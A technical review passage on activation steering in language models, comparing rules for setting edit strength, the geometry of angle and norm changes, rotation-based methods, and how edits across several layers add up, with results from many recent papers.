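With an unscaled difference-of-means vector, g is the vector's length and k is the raw coefficient. For every concept, setting k to 1 then shifts the activation by the gap between the average for text without the concept and the average for text with it. However, that gap depends on the examples. Stories of mortal terror will give a longer fear vector than stories of mild unease, and too few examples make any vector longer than the true gap. The rule also doesn't apply to a vector that doesn't come from two groups of examples.

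A second rule measures how much of the concept is already present at each token and adds only what is missing. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used it to make models follow formatting instructions that were not in the prompt, such as answering in JSON. They took the mean difference between requests with and without the instruction, at the last token of the input, and scaled it to length 1. The edit is

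h′ = h + (z̄ − h·v̂) v̂

Here h·v̂ is the projection of the hidden state onto the concept direction, and z̄ is the mean projection on requests that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 40, a token with a projection of 10 receives an edit of 30, and a token at 38 receives 2. A token at 45 receives −5, so the rule removes some of the concept when the projection is above z̄.

The projection rule is closely related to the gap rule. Averaged over the requests without the instruction, the length it adds is z̄ minus their mean projection, which for a difference-of-means vector is exactly the gap g. But the projection rule adds more to tokens whose projections are further below z̄.

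Across four models, the edit raised accuracy on format instructions from about 10 to about 30 per cent when the prompt didn't mention the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues didn't always use the formula alone to set the strength. For instructions to include or avoid particular words, they also searched over neighbouring values, and for instructions about length, they compared several strengths directly.

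A single target level may be wrong for most tokens. Stolfo and colleagues measured z̄ at the last token of the input but applied it at every position. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a written prompt acts like an edit whose size differs from token to token. It therefore fits a separate coefficient for each position, to bring the edited hidden states closer to those a prompt produces.

Louapre tested a similar idea, clamping, which holds a feature at a fixed level instead of adding a fixed amount to it. For a sparse autoencoder feature representing the Eiffel Tower, clamping made the model mention the tower more often than addition did, with no loss of fluency. An earlier comparison on Gemma models found the opposite, so the advantage may depend on the model or the concept.

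The last rule is specific to sparse autoencoders. These express a hidden state as a sum of features, each with an activation, a number that measures how strongly it is present. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, set the strength of each feature to its mean activation on examples that the model answered correctly:

h′ = h + s a d

In this formula, d is the feature's vector, a is the mean activation, and s is a multiplier that is normally 1. The rule needs no search, and a test on Gemma-2 2B suggests that it gives a good strength. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused, the share of safe requests that it wrongly refused, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

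| Multiplier s | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At a multiplier of 1.5 times the mean activation norm, the model refused many more safe requests than at a multiplier of 1, but no more harmful ones. At a multiplier of 2, it broke down. A multiplier of 1 still increased refusals of safe requests ninefold, so a user who mainly wanted to avoid those might prefer 0.5.

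The result depends on how the experimenter combines a feature's activations across a text. Most features are inactive at most tokens, so a plain mean can be close to zero. When Cho and colleagues used the mean, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell to zero. Using each text's highest activation worked much better, except on long chains of mathematical reasoning, where it gave coefficients too large to be stable.

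Typical activations don't always predict the best strength. For the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama, the highest activation in the training data was 4.77, but Louapre's best coefficient was 8.5. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times the maximum activation. In Llama that would have meant coefficients of about 25 to 50, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish.

### Converting between the rules

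All six rules add a multiple of the same direction, so an experimenter can convert between them by comparing the lengths of the vectors they add. In the table, m is the length of the concept vector as extracted.

| Rule | Vector added to h | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient α | αv | αm / r |
| Fraction of the layer's average norm | c r v̂ | c on average |
| Fraction of the token's own norm | c ‖h‖ v̂ | c at every token |
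| k gaps between groups | k g v̂ | kg / r |
| Matching the projection z̄ | (z̄ − h·v̂) v̂ | (z̄ − h·v̂) / ‖h‖ |
| s times a feature's activation a | s a d | s a ‖d‖ / r |

A relative strength c corresponds to a raw coefficient α = cr/m, where r is the average activation norm and m is the length of v. Suppose the average norm is 300 and the gap is 42. A relative strength of 0.5 then gives an edit of length 150, or 3.6 gaps. The raw coefficient is 3.6 if v has its original length and 150 if v has been scaled to length 1. An edit of half a gap has length 21 and a relative strength of 0.07. The projection rule would add 42 on average, a relative strength of 0.14. Methods that rotate the hidden state are not in the table because they set an angle instead of a length.

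### The FearCaut-Qwen objection

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) argues against using the activation norm as the unit of steering strength. Zhou studied how a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, assesses photographs of buildings after an earthquake. The unedited model identified only 27 per cent of the unsafe buildings. To make it more likely to call a building unsafe, Zhou added a fear vector, calculated as the mean hidden state on frightening scenes minus the mean on neutral ones.

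At layers 22 to 24, where Zhou built the vectors, the average activation norms were 244 to 391, while the gaps between emotional and neutral scenes were only 33 to 59. A full norm is therefore about seven times as large as the gap. Zhou argues that an edit of that size would push the hidden state far outside anything that occurred in training and produce broken text instead of a graded change, and therefore measured edit strength in multiples of the gap.

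The arithmetic is right, but it is an argument against a relative strength of 1, not against measuring strength relative to the norm. A relative scale sets the unit and still allows any strength. Zhou's final edit, for example, can be described as half a gap or as a relative strength of about 0.07, and the vector is the same.

Measuring the edit's strength in gaps also did not identify a safe setting. On a validation set of emotional scenes, adding half a gap of fear raised the share of "fear" answers from 5 to 13 per cent. Adding a whole gap raised it to 18 per cent, but balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the four emotion classes) fell from 0.61 to 0.34, where guessing would score 0.25. Adding two gaps gave 60 per cent "fear" answers and a balanced accuracy of 0.37. For sadness, even half a gap made the model answer "sadness" almost every time. One possible reason is that Zhou measured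 the gap at the last token of the prompt but applied the edit throughout the prompt and the answer, so the total change was larger than the natural difference at one token.

The objection is still good advice about where to begin a search. Xenos and colleagues' grid goes from 0 to 0.1, which in Zhou's model is about 0.7 of a gap. A search on that grid would have skipped the half-gap edit, which raised the share of unsafe buildings identified from 27 to 76 per cent. Computing the gap as well as the norm shows whether the grid is fine enough, and it takes no extra work when the vector is a difference of means.

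Other results confirm that the same relative strength can have different effects at different depths. Raj steered one behaviour, always at a relative strength of 0.20, and measured the change in another. The average change was about 0.036 on a probability scale at a point 42 per cent of the way through the network, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested.

*Look Before You Steer* reports that steering coefficients that worked at layer 22 of the 2-billion-parameter model made the output incoherent at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the higher norm at layer 24, which made the edits about 2.5 times as long. But its definition of the edit implies that the edits grew in proportion to the norm. In that case, the relative strength was the same at both layers but was too high for layer 24.

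Relative strength predicts some of the damage. Across 56 edits in four models, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the increase in the model's loss on ordinary text. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the stronger of two edits always did more harm.) Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. Raj concludes that the relative measure helps separate the choice of layer from the size of the edit, but each model still needs its own search.

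### Relative strengths in recent work

These figures come from different kinds of experiment, so the last column says what each one represents.

| Work | Model | Relative strength | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | about 0.07 | The only tested size usable for fear |
| Raj | Four models with 7–8 billion parameters | 0.20 | Fixed value for comparing layers |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 to 0.63 | Longest edits in the main sweep, relative to the prompt average |
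| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5 | Fixed value, at several middle layers |
| Louapre | Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | Best value for one feature |
| Xenos and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | 0 to 1 | Range of the search, relative to each token's norm |

The usable strengths for fear in Zhou's model and for the Eiffel Tower in Louapre's differ by a factor of about seven. Some of this difference comes from the vectors and tasks, since nudging a choice among a few fixed answers may take a much lower strength than bringing the Eiffel Tower into a reply about starting a business. The number of edited layers also matters, because a strength of 0.5 at several layers is a larger intervention than 0.5 at one. The tokens used to compute the average norm matter too. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over a large dataset, while Louapre used a few lines of a novel.

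The working range for a single vector can also be narrow. In Louapre's search, coefficients below 5 had almost no effect and those above 10 produced repetitive nonsense. With an activation norm of about 15, those limits are relative strengths of 0.33 and 0.67. The best value varied with the prompt. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as a large metal structure, but its business ideas had no obvious connection to the tower. At 11, the tower appeared among the business ideas, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive.

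A search over strengths that increase by a constant factor, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, covers both Zhou's case and Louapre's in five runs. A finer search around the best value can follow. A report of the edit should give the layer, the average norm and the tokens used to compute it, the length of the concept vector, the raw coefficient and the relative strength, so that others can repeat the edit.

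## What an edit does to the direction and length of a hidden state

The angle by which an edit turns a hidden state, and the state's new length, depend on the state's original direction as well as the edit's relative strength.

### Angle and length after an addition

Let k be the cosine between a hidden state h and the concept direction v̂. If r is the length of this particular hidden state, we can split it into a part along v̂ and a part at right angles to it:

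h = r (k v̂ + √(1 − k²) u)

Here u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to v̂. An edit of relative strength c adds c r v̂, which changes only the first part:

h′ = r ((k + c) v̂ + √(1 − k²) u)

By Pythagoras, the squared length of h′ is r² times (k + c)² + 1 − k², which simplifies to 1 + 2ck + c². This gives the two formulas:

‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2ck + c²)

new cosine = (k + c) / √(1 + 2ck + c²)

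Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so k = 0 is a reasonable first guess for a concept unrelated to the text. The table compares this case with a hidden state that already points partly towards the concept.

| Cosine before (k) | Relative strength (c) | Cosine after | Turn | Rise in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 0.5% |
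| 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 26.6° | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 5.3° | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 22.5° | 24% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.81 | 36.3° | 61% |

When the hidden state is orthogonal to the concept (k = 0), raising c from 0.1 to 1 makes the angle of rotation eight times as large and the increase in norm about eighty times as large, so small edits almost purely rotate the hidden state. If the hidden state already points partly towards the concept, the same edit rotates it less and lengthens it more. Subtraction can shorten the hidden state. With k = 0.3 and c = −0.3, the result is orthogonal to the concept and about 5 per cent shorter than the original.

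### The edit that reaches a chosen cosine

An experimenter can also start from the cosine and work back to the edit. Call the target γ. The part of h at right angles to v̂ keeps its length, r√(1 − k²), whatever the edit. For the sum to have cosine γ with v̂, the part along v̂ must be γ/√(1 − γ²) times as long as that. So

c = γ √(1 − k²) / √(1 − γ²) − k

and the norm changes by a factor of √((1 − k²) / (1 − γ²)).

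If the hidden state starts at a cosine of k = 0 with the concept vector, raising the cosine to 0.3 requires a relative strength of c = 0.31 and lengthens the hidden state by 5 per cent. Reaching 0.5 requires c = 0.58 and adds 15 per cent to the length, reaching 0.7 requires c = 0.98 and adds 40 per cent, and reaching 0.9 requires c = 2.06 and more than doubles the length. No finite edit reaches a cosine of 1. A token that starts at k = 0.3 requires c = 0.64 to reach 0.7, rather than 0.98, so a program that edits every token to the same cosine has to recompute c for each one.

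Xenos and colleagues noted that the strengths of their additive edits were not directly comparable with the angles of a rotation method. Measuring the cosine and hidden-state length that each edit produces makes the two kinds of edit comparable.

### Six edits in one plane

Plain addition moves h within the plane that contains h and v̂. Several alternatives also keep h in that plane and differ only in where it ends up. In the table, θ is the original angle between h and v̂, and Δ is a fixed angle.

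| Edit | Edited hidden state | Keeps the norm | Same cosine at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αv̂ | No | No |
| Addition with the norm restored | r (h + αv̂) / ‖h + αv̂‖ | Yes | No |
| Addition matched to a cosine | h + αv̂, with α computed for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a cosine | r (γ v̂ + √(1 − γ²) u) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | r (cos(θ − Δ) v̂ + sin(θ − Δ) u) | Yes | No |
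| Rotation to a cosine, then rescaling | βr (γ v̂ + √(1 − γ²) u) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Rotation by a fixed angle stops at v̂ if Δ is larger than θ. Matched addition gives exactly the same direction as rotation to a cosine, so it is a case of rotation with rescaling, with norm factor β = √((1 − k²) / (1 − γ²)).

Restoring the norm after an addition takes one extra line of code. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does this so that the edit turns the hidden state towards the concept without making it longer.

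You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate each hidden state a fraction t of the way to the concept direction:

ĥ′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) v̂] / sin θ

The method then multiplies the turned vector by the hidden state's original norm. If the hidden state is at right angles to the concept, t = 0.3 turns it by 27 degrees, about the same as adding a vector with c = 0.5. The full method also has a gate that sets t separately for each token. The gate leaves a token's hidden state unchanged if it already points towards the desired side, and turns it further the more it points the other way.

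### Rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, use a plane that doesn't depend on h. One axis is the concept direction. They compute a candidate concept direction at each layer, take the first principal component of these candidates, and keep the part at right angles to the concept as the other axis, b. If P(h) is the projection of h onto this plane, the edit to a target angle φ is

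h′ = h − P(h) + ‖P(h)‖ (cos φ v̂ + sin φ b)

Rotating within a fixed plane leaves everything outside that plane unchanged. Vu and Nguyen prefer this because a plane through h contains whatever else h represents, so rotating within it disturbs all of that. When they swept the angle through a full circle in Qwen2.5-7B, the perplexity of the generated text peaked at 2.7 with the fixed plane and 33.5 with the plane through h, compared with 2.6 for the unedited model.

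However, the same angle is a much smaller edit in the fixed plane. The cosine it reaches is cos φ times the fraction of h's length that lies in the plane. If that fraction is 0.2, no angle can bring the cosine above 0.2, whereas half a turn in the plane through h reverses the whole hidden state. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives this restriction as a reason Angular Steering can have difficulty reaching a required alignment.

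*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points from Angular Steering on sycophancy. It attributes this to the method rotating every input's hidden state to the same target angle, which suits a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal better than a behaviour that varies by degree.

### The least disturbing direction

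Many directions have the same cosine with the concept. Rotation in the plane of h and v̂ picks one of them, and Nguyen and colleagues work out when that is the best choice. Take h and v̂ to have length 1, and look for a vector x of length 1 with cosine γ that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ determines the penalty for a change in each direction. If it penalizes every direction at right angles to the concept equally, the minimum lies in the plane of h and v̂, and rotation is the best edit. Rotation is generally not the best edit if these penalties differ.

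For example, suppose h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the concept is the first axis, and the target cosine is 0.6. Rotation gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks both other coordinates by a fifth. If changing the second coordinate affects the model far more than changing the third, then (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) is a better edit with the same length and cosine. Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ by averaging hhᵀ over ordinary text, which penalizes changes more heavily in directions where hidden states are usually large.

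In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the rotated direction by moving away from it while holding the norm and the cosine fixed. Turning the rest of the hidden state by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) raised perplexity by 5 to 6 per cent, and 0.2 radians raised it by 22 to 23 per cent. Turning toward directions in which hidden states vary a lot did more harm than turning toward random ones. This is decent evidence that the plane of h and v̂ is a good default. It doesn't rule out a better direction of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues compute, because a test of a handful of other directions could easily miss it.

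### The case for keeping the norm

The argument for keeping the norm goes back to Pham and Nguyen (2024), who observed in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* that hidden states in the same layer have roughly equal norms. They argued that a large addition breaks this regularity and can make the model produce gibberish, while an addition small enough to preserve it may have too little effect. Their method reflects an undesirable hidden state across a learned boundary and then adjusts its angle, which keeps the norm unchanged. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* still relies on the same regularity when it restores each hidden state's norm after an edit.

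You et al. found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average norms for correct and incorrect answers differed by less than 1 per cent at every layer. This is good evidence that the norm doesn't represent truthfulness, but not that changing the norm does harm.

With RMSNorm, the next attention or feed-forward part receives the same input whether or not the program restores the norm. This suggests that the norm is less important, although Vu and Nguyen also cite RMSNorm as a reason that it matters.

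The length of a hidden state matters only when a later block adds its output to the stream, because the same output turns a longer hidden state less. An output of length 0.3r at right angles to the hidden state turns a state of length r by 17 degrees and a state of length 1.4r by 12 degrees. If an edit has lengthened the hidden state, restoring the original norm therefore gives later blocks more influence over the edited stream.

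Rotation has strong benchmark results, but they are hard to attribute to preserving the norm because only the rotation used the gate. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, You et al. used rotation to raise Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at picking the one true answer from 34.2 to 50.0 per cent. Adding a difference-of-means vector, without the gate, raised it to only 36.0 per cent.

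In Qwen2.5-7B, rotation without the gate still beat the additive methods on multiple choice, but the quality of its open-ended answers fell sharply at strengths above 0.6. Even with a gate at a fixed threshold, rotation reduced Llama 3.1 8B's share of informative answers from 96 per cent without the edit to 12 per cent at full strength, although the norm never changed.

You and colleagues also compared ungated rotation with addition at equal loss of effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states spread over. Rotation was 8 to 10 points more accurate on multiple choice. But equal loss of rank doesn't mean that the two methods turn hidden states by equal angles, and they also distribute the turning differently across tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) later used the gated rotation, and it warns that some of its comparisons between directions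 mix the effect of rotation with that of the gate.

### Separating the angle from the norm

Aparin and Gaintseva compared the edits directly on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (four Llama, two Qwen and Gemma-2-9B). The concepts came from one dataset on truthfulness, two on sentiment and one on toxicity. For each model and dataset, they computed a difference of means from 256 pairs and applied every edit along that same direction, at one layer three-quarters of the way through the network.

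Linear probes trained on raw hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 81.6 per cent accurate on truthfulness and 92.5 per cent on one of the sentiment datasets. Probes trained on the same hidden states scaled to length 1 scored 81.1 and 92.4. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the two kinds of probe never differed by more than 0.9 points, so for these concepts, at least, removing the length barely affects a linear probe's accuracy. Probes given only the norm scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to guessing.

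This also held in Gemma, where the norms vary much more. At the edited layer, the standard deviation of the last prompt token's norm was 53 per cent of the mean in Gemma and 6 to 9 per cent in the Llama and Qwen models. On generated tokens, it was 21 per cent in Gemma and 11 to 16 per cent in the other instruction-tuned models.

A fixed-length edit is therefore less predictable in Gemma. When k = 0, an edit that turns a token of average norm by 27 degrees turns one with half that norm by 45 degrees and one with 1.5 times that norm by 18 degrees.

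Aparin and Gaintseva then compared the edits at equal target cosines, using the average cosine for edits that don't fix it at each token. Matched addition and rotation to a cosine behaved alike at low targets. At high targets, rotation led to much higher perplexity on Wikipedia text and lower accuracy on MMLU than matched addition did. The two edits produce the same direction, so the extra damage came from rotation keeping the norm unchanged.

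Restoring the norm after plain addition made little difference. Rotation by a fixed angle also keeps the norm, but at high strengths it raised perplexity far more than addition with the norm restored.

Length mattered much more in one pair of edits than in the other, which is odd because the edits within each pair match in direction. Aparin and Gaintseva emphasize how the turn varies from token to token, and the first token may partly explain the difference. In Llama and Qwen, plain addition hardly turns the first token's very long hidden state, but an edit with a target cosine does turn it, which could do widespread damage. Perhaps extra length helps only when the damage is already severe. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unedited would test this.

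The last experiment rotated hidden states to a fixed cosine and varied only their length, from β = 0.9 to β = 1.2. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's, and the change in the target concept's score in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Concept score, β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
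| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

The paper's headline figure, that a modest rise in norm can lower perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, comes from the bottom row, where perplexity falls from 152 times the unedited level to 84 times. A model is useless at either level. At a cosine of 0.3, the rise in norm improves perplexity by about 1 per cent, and at 0.1 it makes perplexity slightly worse.

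The change in angle matters far more than the change in length. Raising the target cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the concept score by 0.7 points but multiplies perplexity by more than four. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was even more sensitive, with perplexity reaching 19 times the unedited level at a cosine of 0.5.

These results support the claim that direction carries the concept, so it makes sense to measure an edit by its angle. They undermine the other half of the argument for rotation, that keeping the norm protects the text. The norm makes little difference in the range where the model still works, and keeping it beyond that range makes the text worse.

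The rotation in this experiment differs slightly from the method that You and colleagues proposed. It has no gate, and it rotates every token to the same cosine instead of moving each one part of the way.

### Why a longer hidden state might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm determines how much a hidden state can represent. If a strong edit adds a concept while keeping the vector at its original length, less room remains for the context. A longer vector would leave more room. They present this as a hypothesis and do not test it directly.

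When the cosine between the hidden state and the concept vector is 0.7, the concept takes up the same share of the hidden state whatever the value of β. The next block also normalises away the hidden state's length before processing it.

A likelier explanation is that a longer hidden state dilutes what the later blocks add. A strong edit gives those blocks an input unlike anything in training, so their outputs may be mostly harmful, and diluting them would then help. After a weak edit their outputs are still useful, so diluting them should do slight harm. The table is consistent with this, since β = 1.2 is a little worse than β = 1.0 at a cosine of 0.1 and much better at 0.7. Measuring the later blocks' outputs, or lengthening hidden states without adding any concept, would help distinguish the two explanations.

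For a single edit with a relative strength of up to about 0.3, restoring the norm makes little difference, because the norm rises by less than 5 per cent when k = 0. Plain addition scaled to each token's norm is the simplest option. For stronger edits, the evidence favours letting the norm rise, but that evidence comes from one layer per model and one way of building the vector, and no experiment went above β = 1.2.

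When edits are made at several layers, the increases in length compound. Three successive edits of c = 0.5, each scaled to the current norm and starting from k = 0, turn the hidden state by 61 degrees and double its length, if we ignore what the blocks write in between. Restoring the norm after each edit would give the same turn without changing the length. Aparin and Gaintseva's results don't show whether restoring the norm is better when several layers are edited.

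## Choosing the layers and token positions to edit

Each additional layer or token position edited adds to the total change. The relative strength at one layer therefore doesn't fully describe the size of an edit that covers several layers or many tokens.

### How edits at several layers add up

Let δ be the difference between the edited and unedited hidden states at some point in the network. Write F(h) for everything the next block adds to the stream, and e for the vector that the program adds after that block. The skip connection carries the stream past the block unchanged, so

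δ ← δ + [F(h + δ) − F(h)] + e

The first term carries all earlier edits forward in full. The bracket is the block's reaction to them.

Suppose a program edits 20 consecutive layers at c = 0.05 each, and the unedited norm grows by 5 per cent per layer. If we ignore the blocks' reactions, the total change is the sum of the 20 edits. If they all share one direction, their lengths add. As a fraction of the final norm, the total is

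0.05 × (1 + 1/1.05 + … + 1/1.05¹⁹) ≈ 0.65

If the edits are all at right angles to one another, their squares add instead:

0.05 × √(1 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05³⁸) ≈ 0.15

If a hidden state is orthogonal to every edit, the first total turns it by 33 degrees and the second by 9 degrees, even though the strength at each layer is the same.

Concept vectors from neighbouring layers tend to be closer to the first case. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) compared mean-difference vectors from the middle layers, where edits had the most effect. The average cosine between them was 0.65 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.61 in Aya-Expanse-8B, and some adjacent pairs reached 0.92. If every pair in the 20-layer example had a cosine of 0.65, the total would be about 0.54 of the final norm.

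To keep the total edit constant as the number of layers, K, increases, each edit has to be divided by a number that depends on how similar the layers' vectors are. The sum of K vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosine ρ has length √(K + K(K − 1)ρ), which is the right divisor. Dividing by √K is therefore correct only if the vectors are orthogonal. With five layers and ρ = 0.65, the right divisor is 4.2, and dividing by √5 ≈ 2.2 instead leaves a total 1.9 times as long as a single edit.

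All of these sums ignore how later blocks react, which could strengthen or weaken the edit. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies models that recover from an edit partway through an answer, suggests that early edits leave more blocks to correct the disturbance. It bases this on Llama-3.3-70B, where such recoveries were easier to interpret after edits at layer 33 than at layer 50. *CircuitSteer* (2026) cites the same possibility as a reason to edit several layers in succession, because each new edit stops the stream from drifting back to its unedited course.

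### Vectors that already contain earlier edits

A difference-of-means vector at a late layer contains every difference that earlier blocks have written into the stream. Suppose three blocks each add 1 to the gap between texts with the concept and texts without it. The vectors extracted after the three blocks then have lengths 1, 2 and 3. Adding each vector in full at its own layer adds 6 in total, twice the natural gap of 3. If each block also widens the gap in proportion to the change it receives, the total reaches 9.

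The simplest remedy is to add, at each layer, that layer's vector minus the previous layer's vector. Chen and colleagues do this with persona vectors when they edit all layers. In the example, the differences are 1, 1 and 1, so the edits add up to the natural gap.

This works only if the differences keep their original lengths. Scaling each one to the same fraction of the activation norm would enlarge the contribution of blocks that add almost nothing to the concept. *Steering at the Source* (2026) suggests many blocks are like this. It extracts persona vectors from the output of each attention and feed-forward part before it joins the residual stream. Adding these vectors strengthened a trait substantially only at one or two attention layers, around layer 20 in a Qwen model and at layer 14 in a Llama model. In earlier layers, the vectors from adjacent attention and feed-forward parts pointed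 in opposite directions, so they partly cancel.

Difference vectors still overshoot if early edits cause later blocks to write more of the concept. Sequential estimation accounts for this. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) estimates the edit for the first layer, runs the examples again with that edit in place, and then estimates the edit for the second layer. In the three-block example, the second edit is zero if the second block responds to the first edit exactly as it would to natural text, because no gap remains, and 1 if it doesn't respond at all.

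Their full method, Linear-AcT, also replaces the fixed addition with a linear map for each coordinate a of the hidden state:

T(a) = ωa + β

The slope ω and the shift β bring the distribution of that coordinate on the source texts close to its distribution on the target texts. With ω = 1, the map reduces to adding the difference of means. A strength λ between 0 and 1 then mixes the original value with the mapped value T(a). Rodríguez and colleagues report that estimating the maps sequentially changes the output more effectively than estimating them for every layer at once. Linear-AcT cut toxic output by a factor of up to 7.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.3 in Llama-3-8B, with little effect on perplexity or MMLU accuracy.

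This approach requires another run of the examples for every edited layer. The later edits also fit only the strength used during estimation. Halving the first edit, for example, changes the gap that the second was meant to close.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the remaining gap as an error for a controller to reduce from layer to layer. It describes ordinary activation addition as proportional control, where each correction is a fixed multiple of the current error. Proportional control leaves an error if something keeps pushing the system away from its target. For example, if each edit halves the gap and each block then adds 1 back, the gap settles at 2. Removing a larger share shrinks the leftover gap but makes overshooting more likely.

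Their method, PID Steering, uses three terms:

edit = K_p × (current gap) + K_i × (sum of the gaps so far) + K_d × (change in the gap since the last layer)

The sum keeps growing while any gap remains, so it eventually removes a constant gap. The last term damps the overshoot that the sum tends to cause. In tests on a randomly initialised 150-layer network and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proportional control alone left a gap. Adding the sum removed the gap after a large overshoot, and adding the last term reduced that overshoot.

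The method uses feedback only while building the vectors, when it measures the gap between the means of two sets of training examples. It doesn't correct for how the model responds to a new prompt. Closing the average gap also doesn't guarantee good text, and the sum can make the edits at late layers large.

### Adding 1/√d of the norm at each layer

A proposal on an online forum gives a fixed formula for edits across many layers. At each layer, the program adds the concept direction with length

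r / √d

where r is the layer's mean activation norm and d is the number of dimensions in the stream. With d = 4,096, the edit is 1/64 of the norm, or c = 0.016.

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, so a hidden state of norm r has a projection of about r/√d onto a random direction. The proposed edit therefore moves the hidden state along the concept direction by about as much as the state would overlap with an unrelated direction by chance.

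This is a sensible unit, but it doesn't show how strong an edit has to be to change the text. Hidden states can vary much more or much less along a concept direction than along a random one. The formula also implies that a stream four times as wide needs half the relative strength, but nothing in the argument supports that. Testing it would require models of very different widths.

The experiments steered four instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, towards and away from safe answers. The edits covered layers from 40 to 90 per cent of the way through each network. Qwen's safety score rose from 89.6 to 97.3 per cent at the proposed strength, but the outputs of all four models collapsed at three times that strength.

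A breaking point shared across models is good evidence for scaling edits to the activation norm. But any other fixed fraction would have made the models' breaking points match just as well, unless their widths differ a lot.

The collapse probably happens because small edits at each layer add up to a large one. In a 32-layer model with d = 4,096, the edited range is about 16 layers. If the edits share one direction and the norm grows by 5 per cent per layer, the accumulation sum is 0.18 of the final norm at the proposed strength and 0.53 at three times that strength. A total of 0.53 raises the cosine with the concept from 0 to 0.47. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, a cosine of 0.5 multiplied perplexity by about eight.

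### One layer, a band or every layer

Editing extra layers can help a great deal or do harm, depending on whether those layers suit the input. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on yes-or-no questions about six traits. The table gives the average probability of the intended answer for one trait, the desire to create allies, with every selected layer edited at full strength.

| Layers edited | Same layers for every question | Best layers for each question | Layers predicted from the prompt |
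|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 98.1% | 97.1% |

The fixed set consists of the layers with the highest average effect when edited alone. By the time three of them were edited, the gain from the first was gone. A different fixed set, chosen without the answers, reached 92.0 per cent with three layers, so using the same layers for every question doesn't always fail. Choosing the best layers for each question requires knowing the intended answer, but a small network can learn to predict those layers from the prompt alone, as the last column shows.

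Editing more layers was partly a way to adjust the total strength of the edit. When Nelwan and Wicaksono searched every set of three layers for the best one for each question, a third of the best sets in Llama included one of the bottom three layers, where the edit did almost nothing, so two edits were enough for those questions. Where editing a third middle layer helped, it raised the probability by another 8 points.

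The same experiments show that editing too many layers can quickly ruin the text. For the allies trait, perplexity rose by more than 100 in 30 answers with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. The other traits and the weaker schedule had very few such failures.

*Where to Steer* (2026) also predicts the best layers from the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, editing the best two layers worked better than editing one for mean-difference vectors, but one layer was better for vectors that a network generates for each input. On open-ended answers, editing two or three layers generally helped with both kinds of vector.

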